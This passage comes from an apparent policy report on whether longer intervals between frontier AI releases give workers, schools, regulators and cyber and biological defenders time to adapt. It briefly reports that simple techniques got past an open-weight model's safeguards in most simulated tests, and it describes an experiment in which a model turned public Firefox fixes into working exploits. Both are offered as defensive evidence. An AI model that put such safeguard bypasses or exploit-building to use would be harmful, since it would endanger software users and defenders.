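| New employer after a layoff | Wages recover slowly; long-term earnings losses average 25% a year | Firms may reduce hiring instead of laying people off |
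| New occupation | About 2.7% of affected US routine workers a year | AI may help people enter new fields, but may also disrupt those fields |
| Recovery of a local economy | Incomplete nine years after Chinese imports levelled off | Office work is less concentrated in single-industry towns |
| Retraining | No reliable figure; weak response among older workers | AI may make teaching cheaper, but the right skills are harder to predict |
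| Different choices by new entrants | About 20 years before computer-intensive employment grew, and still under way after 40 | Students may react sooner, but safe careers are harder to identify |

At Lehr and Restrepo's rate of 2.7% a year, half of the affected workers would have changed occupation after about 25 years, ignoring retirement and new entrants.

Frontier models, by contrast, now arrive every few months. Even at one new model a year, 20 would have arrived before computer-intensive occupations began to grow. No practical release interval gives most displaced workers time to change occupation before the next model.

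Spacing out releases could still help if it let more people adjust before the next disruption, but the gain would probably be small. At Lehr and Restrepo's rate, an extra six months would give about 1.3% of affected workers time to move. For young Americans in exposed jobs, the shortfall grew by 4 percentage points in the 11 months to June 2026. If the shortfall had stopped growing during a six-month delay, the delay would have prevented about 2 points of that increase. That estimate is high, because firms would have kept finding uses for the models they already had.

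People who can keep their jobs by changing what they do might benefit more from spacing releases. If a workplace takes a year or two to reorganise its tasks around a new model, an extra six months between releases is a substantial part of that time. A firm could use it to work out what a trainee should do alongside the current model before a better one changes that role.

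## How long schools, laws and public bodies take to change

Workers who need new skills, or support while they look for another job, depend on schools, legislatures and government agencies, which also need time to change. Some of that time is hard to shorten, such as the four years students spend on a degree. But a problem can also go unsolved for years because nobody with the power to act thinks it is urgent, and a longer interval between frontier models would not change that.

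### Schools

School systems adapt to AI in stages. Officials write guidance on how pupils and teachers may use it, and districts train teachers. Changing exams takes longer, and changing what schools teach takes longer still. In the last stage, people who learned under the new arrangements start work.

Surveys by the US research organisation RAND tracked how quickly school districts responded to AI. *Teachers slow to embrace AI*, an article from the California School Boards Association, reports that in autumn 2023, a year after ChatGPT came out, 5% of US districts had an AI policy for students and 31% were developing one. According to Education Week (2025), 23% of districts had trained teachers to use AI by autumn 2023, and 48% had done so by autumn 2024. If districts kept to their plans, nearly three quarters would have done so by autumn 2025.

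It took about two years for half of districts to offer any training, and in autumn 2024 only 43% of teachers said they had received some. Historically advantaged districts were the most likely to have provided or planned it, so the national average understates how long other districts need. eSchool News' *AI use is on the rise, but is guidance keeping pace?* (2026) reports that AI use rose by more than 15 percentage points among both pupils and teachers within one to two years, while training and policy lagged behind.

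By 2026, most school districts seem to have had written AI guidelines, but these may not have reached the classroom. An opinion article in American Courant cites a survey in which nearly 80% of district technology leaders said they had guidelines, up sharply from a year earlier. According to the article, most teachers say they can't find them. The article is a second-hand source, but Education Week (2026) describes a similar problem. Experts cited there attribute teachers' reluctance to use AI partly to a lack of strong guidance from school leaders.

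Guidance could probably have come sooner, because a district can adapt another district's policy and a state can set a deadline. Route Fifty's *State leaders can shape responsible AI use in schools, report finds* (2025) reports that two states had gone beyond recommending AI policies and required schools to develop them, along with training programmes. Ohio gave every district until 1 July 2026 to adopt a policy.

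The later stages have minimum lengths, however urgent the problem. A teacher can move an essay from homework to the classroom next week, but an exam board can't fairly change an exam for pupils who are halfway through the course. If the course lasts two years, the first pupils sit the new exam two years after teachers start on the new material. A curriculum that builds from year to year takes longer. If American schools introduced one in kindergarten and extended it by a grade each year, the first pupils to complete it would leave school 13 years later.

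A student who began a four-year degree in autumn 2022 was in their first term when ChatGPT appeared and graduated in spring 2026. In that time, OpenAI released 13 main versions of the models behind ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.5. A child who started kindergarten the same autumn will finish school in 2035 and could finish a degree in 2039. Reforms take longer than these minimum times because people first have to agree on them, write them and try them out.

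No practical release interval could be as long as a new curriculum takes, but a longer interval could help somewhat with teacher training. The share of districts offering this training rose by 25 percentage points in a year, so at that rate an extra six months would let about another 12% of districts train teachers before the next model. The benefit would be smaller than this suggests, because much of what teachers learn, such as requiring pupils to say how they used AI, stays useful when models improve.

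### From a problem to an enforced rule

Before a new rule can protect anyone, somebody has to notice a harm and show that it is more than an isolated case. The legislature may then have to pass a law giving an agency the power to act. The agency writes detailed rules, businesses get time to comply, and officials start to enforce the rules.

*Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, describes how US agencies write rules. Staff gather evidence, decide whether a rule is necessary and get approval from their managers. They then draft the rule and analyse its effects, such as the costs for small businesses. A White House office reviews significant rules from most agencies, generally within 90 days. The agency then publishes its proposal and invites public comments. It responds to the comments, revises the text if necessary, sends a significant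 rule for a second review and publishes the final version.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) traced 16 federal rules through the rulemaking process. They took just over four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. Rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, averaged just over a year, while those from the Food and Drug Administration averaged seven. GAO warns that the sample does not represent all agencies or rules. The start dates are estimates, because staff had sometimes worked on an issue for years before the official start.

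Other studies give shorter times, partly because they start counting later. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen counted from when a rule first appeared in the government's regulatory agenda. By this measure, economically significant rules took about 2.5 years, according to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016), and almost four years at the Environmental Protection Agency. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* gives an average of 4.4 years for economically significant rules when the agency first published an advance notice asking for early views.

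The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, measured the time from the published proposal to the final rule and found a median of 401 days. It concludes that long delays are a problem at certain agencies, not throughout the federal government. The median is compatible with GAO's average of four years because it leaves out the time spent preparing the proposal. In most of GAO's cases, that preparation took at least as long as finishing the rule. None of these figures includes the time Congress needs to pass a law.

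How long a rule takes depends partly on priorities. Officials told GAO that complex topics and new issues take longer, which would apply to AI. But they also said that a rule may move faster if it has a legal deadline or the backing of senior managers, while others wait because staff are busy elsewhere. Rules with large economic effects did not consistently take longer than other rules.

### The EU AI Act

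The European Union's AI Act shows how these delays add up. It bans some uses of AI, sets duties for high-risk uses and has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. High-risk uses include analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications, according to Euronews (2025).

The table below lists the law's main steps, including those in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, alongside OpenAI's main model versions. Version numbers measure progress only roughly, because OpenAI decides which improvements get a new number.

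| Step | Date | Years since proposal | OpenAI's latest main version | New main versions since previous step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the law | April 2021 | 0 | GPT-3 | – |
| Parliament and governments agree | December 2023 | 2.6 | GPT-4 | 2 |
| Law enters into force | August 2024 | 3.3 | GPT-4o | 1 |
| First bans apply | February 2025 | 3.8 | o1 | 1 |
| Rules for general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 4.3 | o3 | 3 |
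| Enforcement of those rules begins | August 2026 | 5.3 | GPT-5.6 | 7 |
| Ban on AI for sexual deepfakes applies | December 2026 | 5.6 | GPT-6.2 | 3 |
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | December 2027 | 6.6 | – | – |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products apply | August 2028 | 7.3 | – | – |

OpenAI released 17 main versions between the law's proposal and December 2026. Three of them, GPT-4, GPT-5 and GPT-6, began a new generation. The law's rules for high-risk uses still do not apply. More releases now occur during a year of legal delay than before. OpenAI released three main versions in the 39 months before the law entered into force and seven in the year to August 2026.

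The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply five days before GPT-5 came out. Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* reports that the rules covered new models immediately, while suppliers of older models had until 2027 to adapt them. The European Commission could not enforce the rules during their first year.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them because, according to the law firm Cooley, the technical standards were not ready and companies could not be sure how to demonstrate compliance. The European Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57 on 16 June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, and the member states' governments adopted it on 29 June. The Council of the EU's *Artificial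 Intelligence*, a statement on behalf of those governments, says legislators gave the new dates "utmost priority" because of the August deadline. The postponement took just over seven months from proposal to adoption, compared with 37 months for the original law.

Longer intervals between models would probably not have prevented the postponement, since companies needed the missing standards for old models as much as for new ones. The postponement gave companies more time to adapt but made the public wait longer for protection. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the rules will cover stand-alone high-risk systems already on the market before December 2027 only if they are substantially modified afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not they are modified. A company that sells a CV-screening tool to private employers in 2027 may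 therefore never have to meet the new requirements, as long as the tool is not substantially modified.

### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Writers on law and technology use the term "pacing problem" for the tendency of technology to change faster than the law. (The term does not refer to deliberately slowing AI.) Larry Downes described the problem in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), writing that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change in small steps.

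Legislators may not be able to make up for slow lawmaking by starting earlier, because of a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge of the University of Aston argued that people can't easily predict a technology's effects until it is in wide use, but by then it has become difficult and expensive to change.

The AI Act shows how slow lawmaking can both help and hurt. The 2021 proposal sorted AI mainly by use, which did not suit chatbots that can do many different things. ChatGPT appeared while legislators were still working on the text, so they could add rules for general-purpose models in 2023. If they had finished in early 2022, they would soon have had to reopen the law. But because of the exemption for systems already on the market, more systems escape the rules the longer those rules take to arrive.

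The dilemma supports slower diffusion more clearly than it supports a later release. Suppose the harms of a new kind of AI become clear one year after its release, and an agency then needs four years to make a rule. If businesses depend on the technology so much by the third year after release that changing it is very expensive, the rule arrives two years too late. If they took five years to become that dependent, it would arrive just in time.

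A six-month release hold would not help by itself in this example. It would delay the release, the evidence of harm, the businesses' dependence and the rule by six months each, so the rule would still be two years late. The agency gains only if it can do some of its work during the hold, for example by studying how a limited group uses the model. If it used the full six months productively, the rule would be 18 months late. Halving the time it takes to make the rule would help more, because the rule would be ready after three years without any delay to the model.

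Delaying the next model could be more useful than delaying the first if the next model would otherwise make businesses dependent sooner or change the harms the rule has to cover.

Collingridge wanted innovation to proceed in manageable steps that match the pace of human learning, with flexible designs that let people learn from mistakes quickly and with little loss. He did not recommend holding back every technology until its makers had proved it safe. Supporters of spacing could cite him in favour of a slower pace, but OpenAI could also cite him in defence of iterative deployment, because frequent releases keep each step small.

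### Why politics lags behind AI

In the June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI can go from "an amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country of geniuses in a data centre. He worried that even the measures policymakers were starting to consider were at least a year behind.

However, Amodei does not blame slow procedures alone. In 2023 and 2024, most policymakers were hard to convince that AI needed special rules, and nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how to test for them. He thinks detailed laws written then might well have imposed pointless duties and missed the most important risks. Anthropic had repeatedly met this problem in its own voluntary safety policy. He says 95% of the effort spent on a fixed list of requirements can easily go into things that turn out to matter very little.

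Anthropic therefore supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests, such as California's SB 53 in 2025. By June 2026, Amodei wanted independent testers to check the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, which he modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight of aircraft safety, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

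The evidence changed most between 2024 and 2026. Amodei says Mythos proved that AI models now matter for national security. This suggests that politicians respond to capabilities they can see, but holding a model back from general release need not hide its capabilities from them. Mythos was not on general release when it prompted the White House to rethink its policy. Staged access gave policymakers evidence without giving every criminal the model, so it partly resolves the Collingridge dilemma for dangers that experts can demonstrate. It would work less well for effects on schoolwork or friendship, which may appear only when millions of people use a model.

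In June, Amodei proposed addressing the mismatch by speeding up policy rather than slowing down AI. He also wanted regulators to move faster where AI could bring benefits. A drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through US or European approval, and he expects AI to overload that process with new drugs. Longer intervals between models would make the regulators' work easier, but patients might wait longer for treatment.

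In *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, saanyaojha contrasts AI's feedback loop, which takes weeks, with a political one that depends on elections, agency procedures and committee calendars. But saanyaojha adds that democratic institutions are slow by design, because they need legitimacy, deliberation and limits on their power. Amodei agrees that governments should usually not act hastily, since their powers are so great.

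### When governments hurry

During the COVID-19 pandemic, US agencies skipped much of the usual process. The law lets an agency with good cause, such as an emergency, issue a rule without first asking for comments. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) counted 45 major rules that agencies issued without a prior proposal in 2020 and 24 in 2021, up from between three and ten a year before the pandemic. The health department declared an emergency on 31 January 2020 and in April issued a rule that temporarily made Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, more flexible.

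Agencies issued the COVID rules quickly, but only 33% of those rules reported their expected economic effects, compared with 93% of the interim rules issued before the pandemic. Agencies asked for comments afterwards on almost all the interim rules GAO reviewed, but more than half of those rules had no later final version.

The COVID rules may also have been easier to issue than rules for AI would be. Thirty of the 55 implemented a loan programme for small businesses, and Congress had told the responsible agency to skip the usual notice. Rules for lending people money are likely to meet less resistance than rules that put new duties on a powerful industry.

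An authority can act quickly against an AI product if existing law covers the problem. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in late March 2023, four months after its launch, over concerns about privacy and children. It lifted the ban in April after OpenAI made changes, including a tool to check that users were at least 13.

New AI laws can be passed fairly quickly too. The EU's ban on AI systems that make sexual deepfakes followed a scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Legislators put the ban in the same bill that postponed the high-risk rules. They reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, as Agence Europe reports, and the ban applied from 2 December. It helped that the harm was obvious and a suitable bill was already under discussion.

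Guidance can appear even faster when an organisation controls its own rules. The journal *Science* banned text written by chatbots in January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's launch. By July 2025, it instead expected authors to fully disclose their use of AI. A journal can correct a hasty rule by announcing a change, without the new legislation usually needed to correct a law.

Much of the usual delay in changing laws and rules is a matter of choice. Agencies can postpone public comment and legislators can meet a deadline when they feel enough pressure. It is harder to speed up the work of learning a technology's effects or agreeing on who should bear the cost of a rule.

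A short release hold would be most useful to a government that already had the legal power to act or had a rule nearly ready. In the United States, a major rule normally has to wait 60 days before it takes effect, although agencies can waive this for good cause. A hold of 60 to 90 days would cover that wait but very little of the rulemaking process, which took four years on average for the rules in GAO's 2009 sample.

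## How long cyber and biological defences take to build

Security teams can often act without waiting for a new law, but they have only until a dangerous capability becomes cheap or comes in an open-weight model, when attackers will have it too. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a US research centre, calls this period an adaptation buffer. It begins when people know that a capability that could be misused is coming, and ends when it is widely available.

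### Toner's case against permanent restriction

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner accepts most of a common argument about AI and terrorism. The argument is that models may soon make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a biological weapon, that some people will try, and that society can't yet reliably stop them. A single successful attack could kill thousands or even millions of people.

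Toner rejects the usual conclusion that governments must keep such models away from most people indefinitely. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had proposed a policy of this kind that would track advanced chips, protect models' parameters from theft and build safeguards into the models.

Toner sees falling costs as the weakness in this policy. Training the best model of the day gets more expensive every year, but once somebody has reached a given level of performance, the cost of matching it falls very quickly. A government can learn who is building the most advanced AI by watching the few companies with enormous data centres, but to stop beginners from hacking a power grid, it has to control a fixed level of capability, which needs less and less equipment. Toner writes that something that required a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip in a laptop only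 a couple of years later.

She compares this to an imaginary world in which building a nuclear bomb takes less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch large stocks of uranium and the plants that enrich it. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

Toner therefore wants society to use the buffer to become more resilient. Governments could teach infrastructure operators about the attacks they will soon face and help them change their security practices. Companies could build the newest AI capabilities into defensive software before attackers get them. For biology, her list includes screening DNA orders, detecting outbreaks earlier, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. Many of the measures do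 not involve AI. Toner is not a specialist in either field and offers these only as a sketch.

Developers and governments can lengthen a buffer by delaying when a capability becomes widely available, and Toner supports limited, targeted efforts to do so. Researchers can also lengthen it by predicting the capability earlier, which doesn't require anyone to go without a model. For instance, some AI companies run trials to measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a biological weapon. In 2025, Toner thought such evidence was already clear enough for society to start preparing for models that help novices make known pathogens.

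She acknowledges that this may not work. If AI advances very fast, several new threats could arrive within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil. Someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Infrastructure operators could also be very hard to reform.

Toner also excludes loss of control, the danger that AI models themselves act against people. Societies have often adapted to criminals' use of new tools, but they have no experience of machines more capable than humans, and she is much less hopeful that adaptation would be enough in that case. Her argument also does not count against policies aimed at the frontier, such as export controls on the chips needed to develop the largest models.

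The argument supports longer release intervals only under some conditions. Holding back a frontier model gives defenders more time to prepare if it also delays the open-weight models that match it. If those models arrive on the same date anyway, a hold that the developer keeps secret gives defenders less time, because they learn about the danger later.

### Measuring the lag

The lag between frontier models and open-weight ones gives a rough idea of how long a buffer lasts. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the lag by finding when a publicly available proprietary model, one whose developer keeps the parameters private, first scored at least as high on a benchmark as a given open-weight model. The parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, became public on 4 November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 64 days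 earlier. On 3 December, Kimi was still the best open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so an average is more informative than the figure for a single date. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found an average of four months.

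Epoch's method favours open-weight models. Because benchmark scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if the model beat the older proprietary one in at least 5% of the recalculations. If Epoch had instead required the open-weight model to have the higher main score, the average lag would have been six months.

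Other researchers have measured particular abilities. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested open-weight models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer simulated attacks, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an Epoch index of cyber ability. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* separates public benchmarks from private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly.

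| Ability compared | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Short hacking tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| Long simulated cyberattacks | Nearly 7 months | AISI |
| Cyber ability on Epoch's index | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
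| Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

Open-weight models lag further behind on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. If so, the usual figures understate the buffer for unfamiliar work.

It is even unclear whether open-weight models are further behind in hacking or in general ability. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Its general ability matched that of a model from December 2025, but its hacking ability matched that of one from February 2026. GLM-5.2 was therefore less far behind in hacking, whereas Epoch's figures suggest that open-weight models are further behind in hacking.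 AISI also found that the cyber lag had shrunk from between six and ten months in 2025 to between four and seven, while Epoch found that the general lag had grown slightly, from three months to four.

For hacking, a buffer of four to seven months is a reasonable working estimate, but AISI warns that the past lag does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jumps of spring 2026.

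Claude Mythos was one of those jumps, so it provides a partial check. Anthropic announced it in April, and Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.3 in August. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report for Anthropic that GLM-5.3 can also build complete, sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but Fasano and colleagues cite a separate CAISI assessment that also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

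This buffer lasted about six months counting from the day Anthropic's staff began using Mythos, between four and five months from the public announcement, and less than three from the general release of Claude Fable 5. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai extended the buffer by delaying publication of its model's parameters for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability.

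### Falling prices

A capability keeps spreading after the first open-weight model has it, because it gets cheaper to use. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of answering PhD-level science questions with 75% accuracy was 30 cents a question in January 2025 and fell to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

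The price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest when that level is new, by about 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter two years later. At the initial rate, an attack that needed $1,000 of computing would cost about $116 six months later. This is only an illustration, because Roodman and Bye measured prices for mathematics, science and games, and even among those the rate of decline varied from seven-fold to 19-fold a year. In a comment on their article, Nils Lehr notes that AI companies make losses, so part of the fall may come from subsidies, though an attacker benefits from a low price either way.

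Hacking shows some signs of the same pattern. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 to run with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, which got just as far and came out less than seven months later. Hardware is becoming less of an obstacle too. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip matched frontier performance within a year, faster than Toner's couple of years.

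The buffer therefore ends at different times for different attackers. A well-funded criminal group may get a capability when the first open-weight model that has it is released, and an amateur with a home computer may get it some months later.

### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

An attacker needs only one exploitable flaw, but a defender who finds a flaw has to report it, wait for someone to write and test a fix, and get that fix installed on every affected machine. AI has sped up finding flaws far more than installing fixes.

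AI models can now find software flaws in weeks. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Mozilla's Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in 2025. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, an early version of Mythos then found 271 more, which Mozilla fixed in a single release. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports 423 Firefox security fixes in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months.

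Mozilla could write and ship fixes that quickly because it controls Firefox's updates and has its own security team, which had been working around the clock since February. A volunteer who maintains a small program in the evenings would struggle with a hundredth of those reports. Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities across critical software, each of which added to somebody's workload.

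Publishing the details of a flaw informs users but also helps attackers. Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix to protect people who are slow to update, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. However, Firefox's code is public, so an attacker can read a fix and work out the flaw before users receive the update. Security researchers call the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users the patch gap.

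*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports a test of how well GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could use the patch gap. The researchers gave the model only the information that was public when each version of Firefox came out, and up to 48 hours to build a working exploit. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. A user only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

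The experiment was harder than it looks from those figures. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on another, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed, although they cost about as much.

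Still, the result means that a defender may have less than two days once a fix is public, even after an adaptation buffer of months. A one-off clean-up during the buffer can't solve this, because developers will keep publishing fixes afterwards, so they need a permanently faster process. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, but that might not be enough, so Ament and colleagues suggest that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to send them out.

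Testing is the tempting stage to shorten, but an untested fix might disable the computers it is meant to protect, such as those in a hospital. In November 2026, after a string of outages at large organisations, the Associated Press reported that rushing to repair flaws found by AI can cause failures. The US director of national intelligence blamed such repairs for an outage at the National Security Agency. Microsoft said its outage did not stem from AI.

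Installation is usually the slowest stage. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* looked at known flaws in devices such as firewalls, which connect an organisation's network to the internet. Organisations took a median of 32 days to repair these flaws, and fully repaired only about 54% of them during the year. That median is well within the buffer, but nearly half of the flaws stayed at least partly open for longer than the buffer.

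In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria (2026) reported that, as of September 2026, he had seen no increase in attacks that use previously unknown flaws. He thinks this is probably because criminals still make plenty of money from flaws that are years old. If he is right, doing a better job of installing existing fixes would currently prevent more harm than waiting longer to release the next model.

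*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures known as "Black October" and cites a Wall Street Journal report that the specialists who respond to cyberattacks were strained. Lambert thinks the system seems to be working, because more people and money are going into repairs, but he expects the number of newly reported vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off. Disclosures are not attacks, and criminals could have found many of these flaws anyway. But a team that has to install several urgent fixes in a week will take longer to install each one.

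### Old machines in hospitals and factories

Industrial and medical equipment takes the longest to secure. A hospital scanner or factory controller can stay in use for well over a decade, sometimes after its manufacturer has stopped supporting the software. Operators can't restart a power plant or an intensive care monitor whenever a fix is released. Someone may also have to test the fix on that machine, because a fault could injure a person. In some cases, only the manufacturer can change the software.

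In May 2017, the WannaCry attack disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England, although Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw in March. The trusts had not installed the fix or were using versions of Windows too old to receive it in the normal way. They had about two months to act, the same as the head start that Anthropic's partners got with Mythos, and they did not need to find the flaw or write the fix.

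The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* warns that a ransomware crew (criminals who lock up an organisation's data and demand payment) can change tactics in a week, while a hospital can't.

However, a hospital can become safer without replacing its scanners. Within a few months it could separate them from the rest of its network, make backups that an intruder can't reach and rehearse treating patients with paper records. The scanners would still have their flaws, but attackers would have a harder time reaching them and the hospital would recover faster from an attack.

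### Biological defences

The length of the buffer is much less certain in biology. AISI's figures cover only hacking, and AISI warns against applying them to anything else. In early 2025, OpenAI wrote about Deep Research, a tool based on an early version of its o3 model, that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores above o3 on Epoch AI's index of general ability. If biological ability follows general ability, the buffer in biology lasted a little over a year.

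That is a big assumption, because the index does not measure biology, and a person with a capable model still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. But safeguards may not make up for the difference. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models in the comparison.

Screening DNA orders is one of the cheaper defences. Companies that make DNA on request check each order and the customer's identity. Many large suppliers had done this voluntarily for years, so getting everyone to take part is what takes time. President Biden called for screening rules in his October 2023 order on AI, and officials published a framework in April 2024. Buyers with federal funding were due to follow it from April 2025, 18 months after the order. In May 2025, President Trump told officials to revise or replace the framework. A country that starts from nothing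 probably can't finish such a rule within a buffer of a few months, especially if its government changes.

Outbreak detection systems also take more than a few months to build. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention set up a national programme to test wastewater for the COVID-19 virus in September 2020 and added the results to its public data website in February 2022, about 17 months later. That programme tested for a known virus. A system for detecting unfamiliar pathogens has to examine much more genetic material, and officials have to decide in advance how to respond if it raises an alarm.

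Protective equipment can be handed out quickly if it is already in a warehouse. The United States used up much of its national stock of protective masks during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced them when COVID-19 arrived more than ten years later, when every country wanted masks at once. Nobody had paid manufacturers to refill the stockpile, although they could have refilled it within any plausible buffer.

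Vaccines for new diseases have become much faster to develop. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and the United Kingdom authorised a vaccine in December, less than 11 months later. Vaccine developers could build on years of work on related viruses and vaccine technology. Producing and distributing enough doses for the world took much longer. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international body that funds vaccine research, wants vaccines to be ready for initial authorisation within 100 days of identifying a threat.

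Governments can use the buffer to pay for factories, trial networks and research on whole families of viruses, so that developing and producing a vaccine takes less time after an outbreak. Nobody can develop the vaccine itself in advance if the pathogen does not exist yet.

### Which defences fit inside the buffer

The table compares these lead times with a buffer of four to seven months. That range is based on hacking, so it is only a rough guide for the biological defences. The times for isolating and replacing old machines are estimates.

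| Defence | Time needed | Fits in four to seven months? |
|---|---|---|
| Searching well-maintained software for flaws | Weeks | Yes |
| Shipping browser fixes | About a week | Yes, but attackers can use a published fix within two days |
| Installing fixes on firewalls and similar devices | Median of 32 days | For about half of the flaws |
| Isolating old hospital and factory machines, and rehearsing recovery | Months | Probably, if staff are available |
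| Replacing those machines | Years | No |
| Making DNA screening a condition of public funding | About 18 months to the planned start | Only if the rule is nearly ready |
| Monitoring wastewater for a known virus | About 17 months to national public data | No |
| Distributing protective equipment | Days or weeks from a stockpile | Yes, if the stockpile exists |
| Developing a vaccine after an outbreak | 11 months in 2020; the target is 100 days | Only at the target speed |

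An extra three months would change few of these answers. It would help most with installing fixes and isolating old machines, which many organisations are partway through when the buffer ends. For DNA screening, outbreak detection and vaccines, starting a year earlier matters more than a somewhat later release, so good forecasts may be more useful than delaying the release.

Another buffer period in cybersecurity has already begun. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security than those in AISI's earlier tests and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. If open-weight models follow four to seven months after OpenAI's own September 2026 assessment of Astra's hacking ability, as GLM-5.2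 did after an earlier model, defenders have until some time between January and April 2027.

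## Whether adaptation continues while a model is held back

A release hold gives society extra time before a new capability becomes widely available. The value of that time depends on what people can do while only the developer and a few partners have the model. It also depends on how much the hold shifts the dates of later releases, which is often less than one might expect.

### An example timetable

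Suppose a developer finishes a model every four months, in January, May and September, and normally releases each one immediately. A rule then delays each release by three months, starting with the January model.

| What has to wait three months | First model public | Second model public | Third model public | Gap between releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | January | May | September | 4 months |
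| Public release | April | August | December | 4 months |
| Public release and training of the successor | April | November | June | 7 months |
| Research use of the new model | January | May to August | September to March | 4 to 7 months |

A release hold alone delays every model by three months, but the models still arrive four months apart. Only the first delayed model arrives after a longer gap, of seven months, because the previous model came out in September without a delay. Society gets three months' warning of each delayed model if the developer reveals that it exists.

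If the successor's training also has to wait, it starts in April instead of January. The successor is then finished in August and becomes public in November. Over two years, the public gets three new models instead of six, so this rule gives society a longer interval between releases as well as a warning.

Making a developer wait before using a new model for research gives no warning, but it may slow later progress. The delay to the next model ranges from zero, if the developer can build it just as well with older models, to three months, if the developer can do nothing without the new one.

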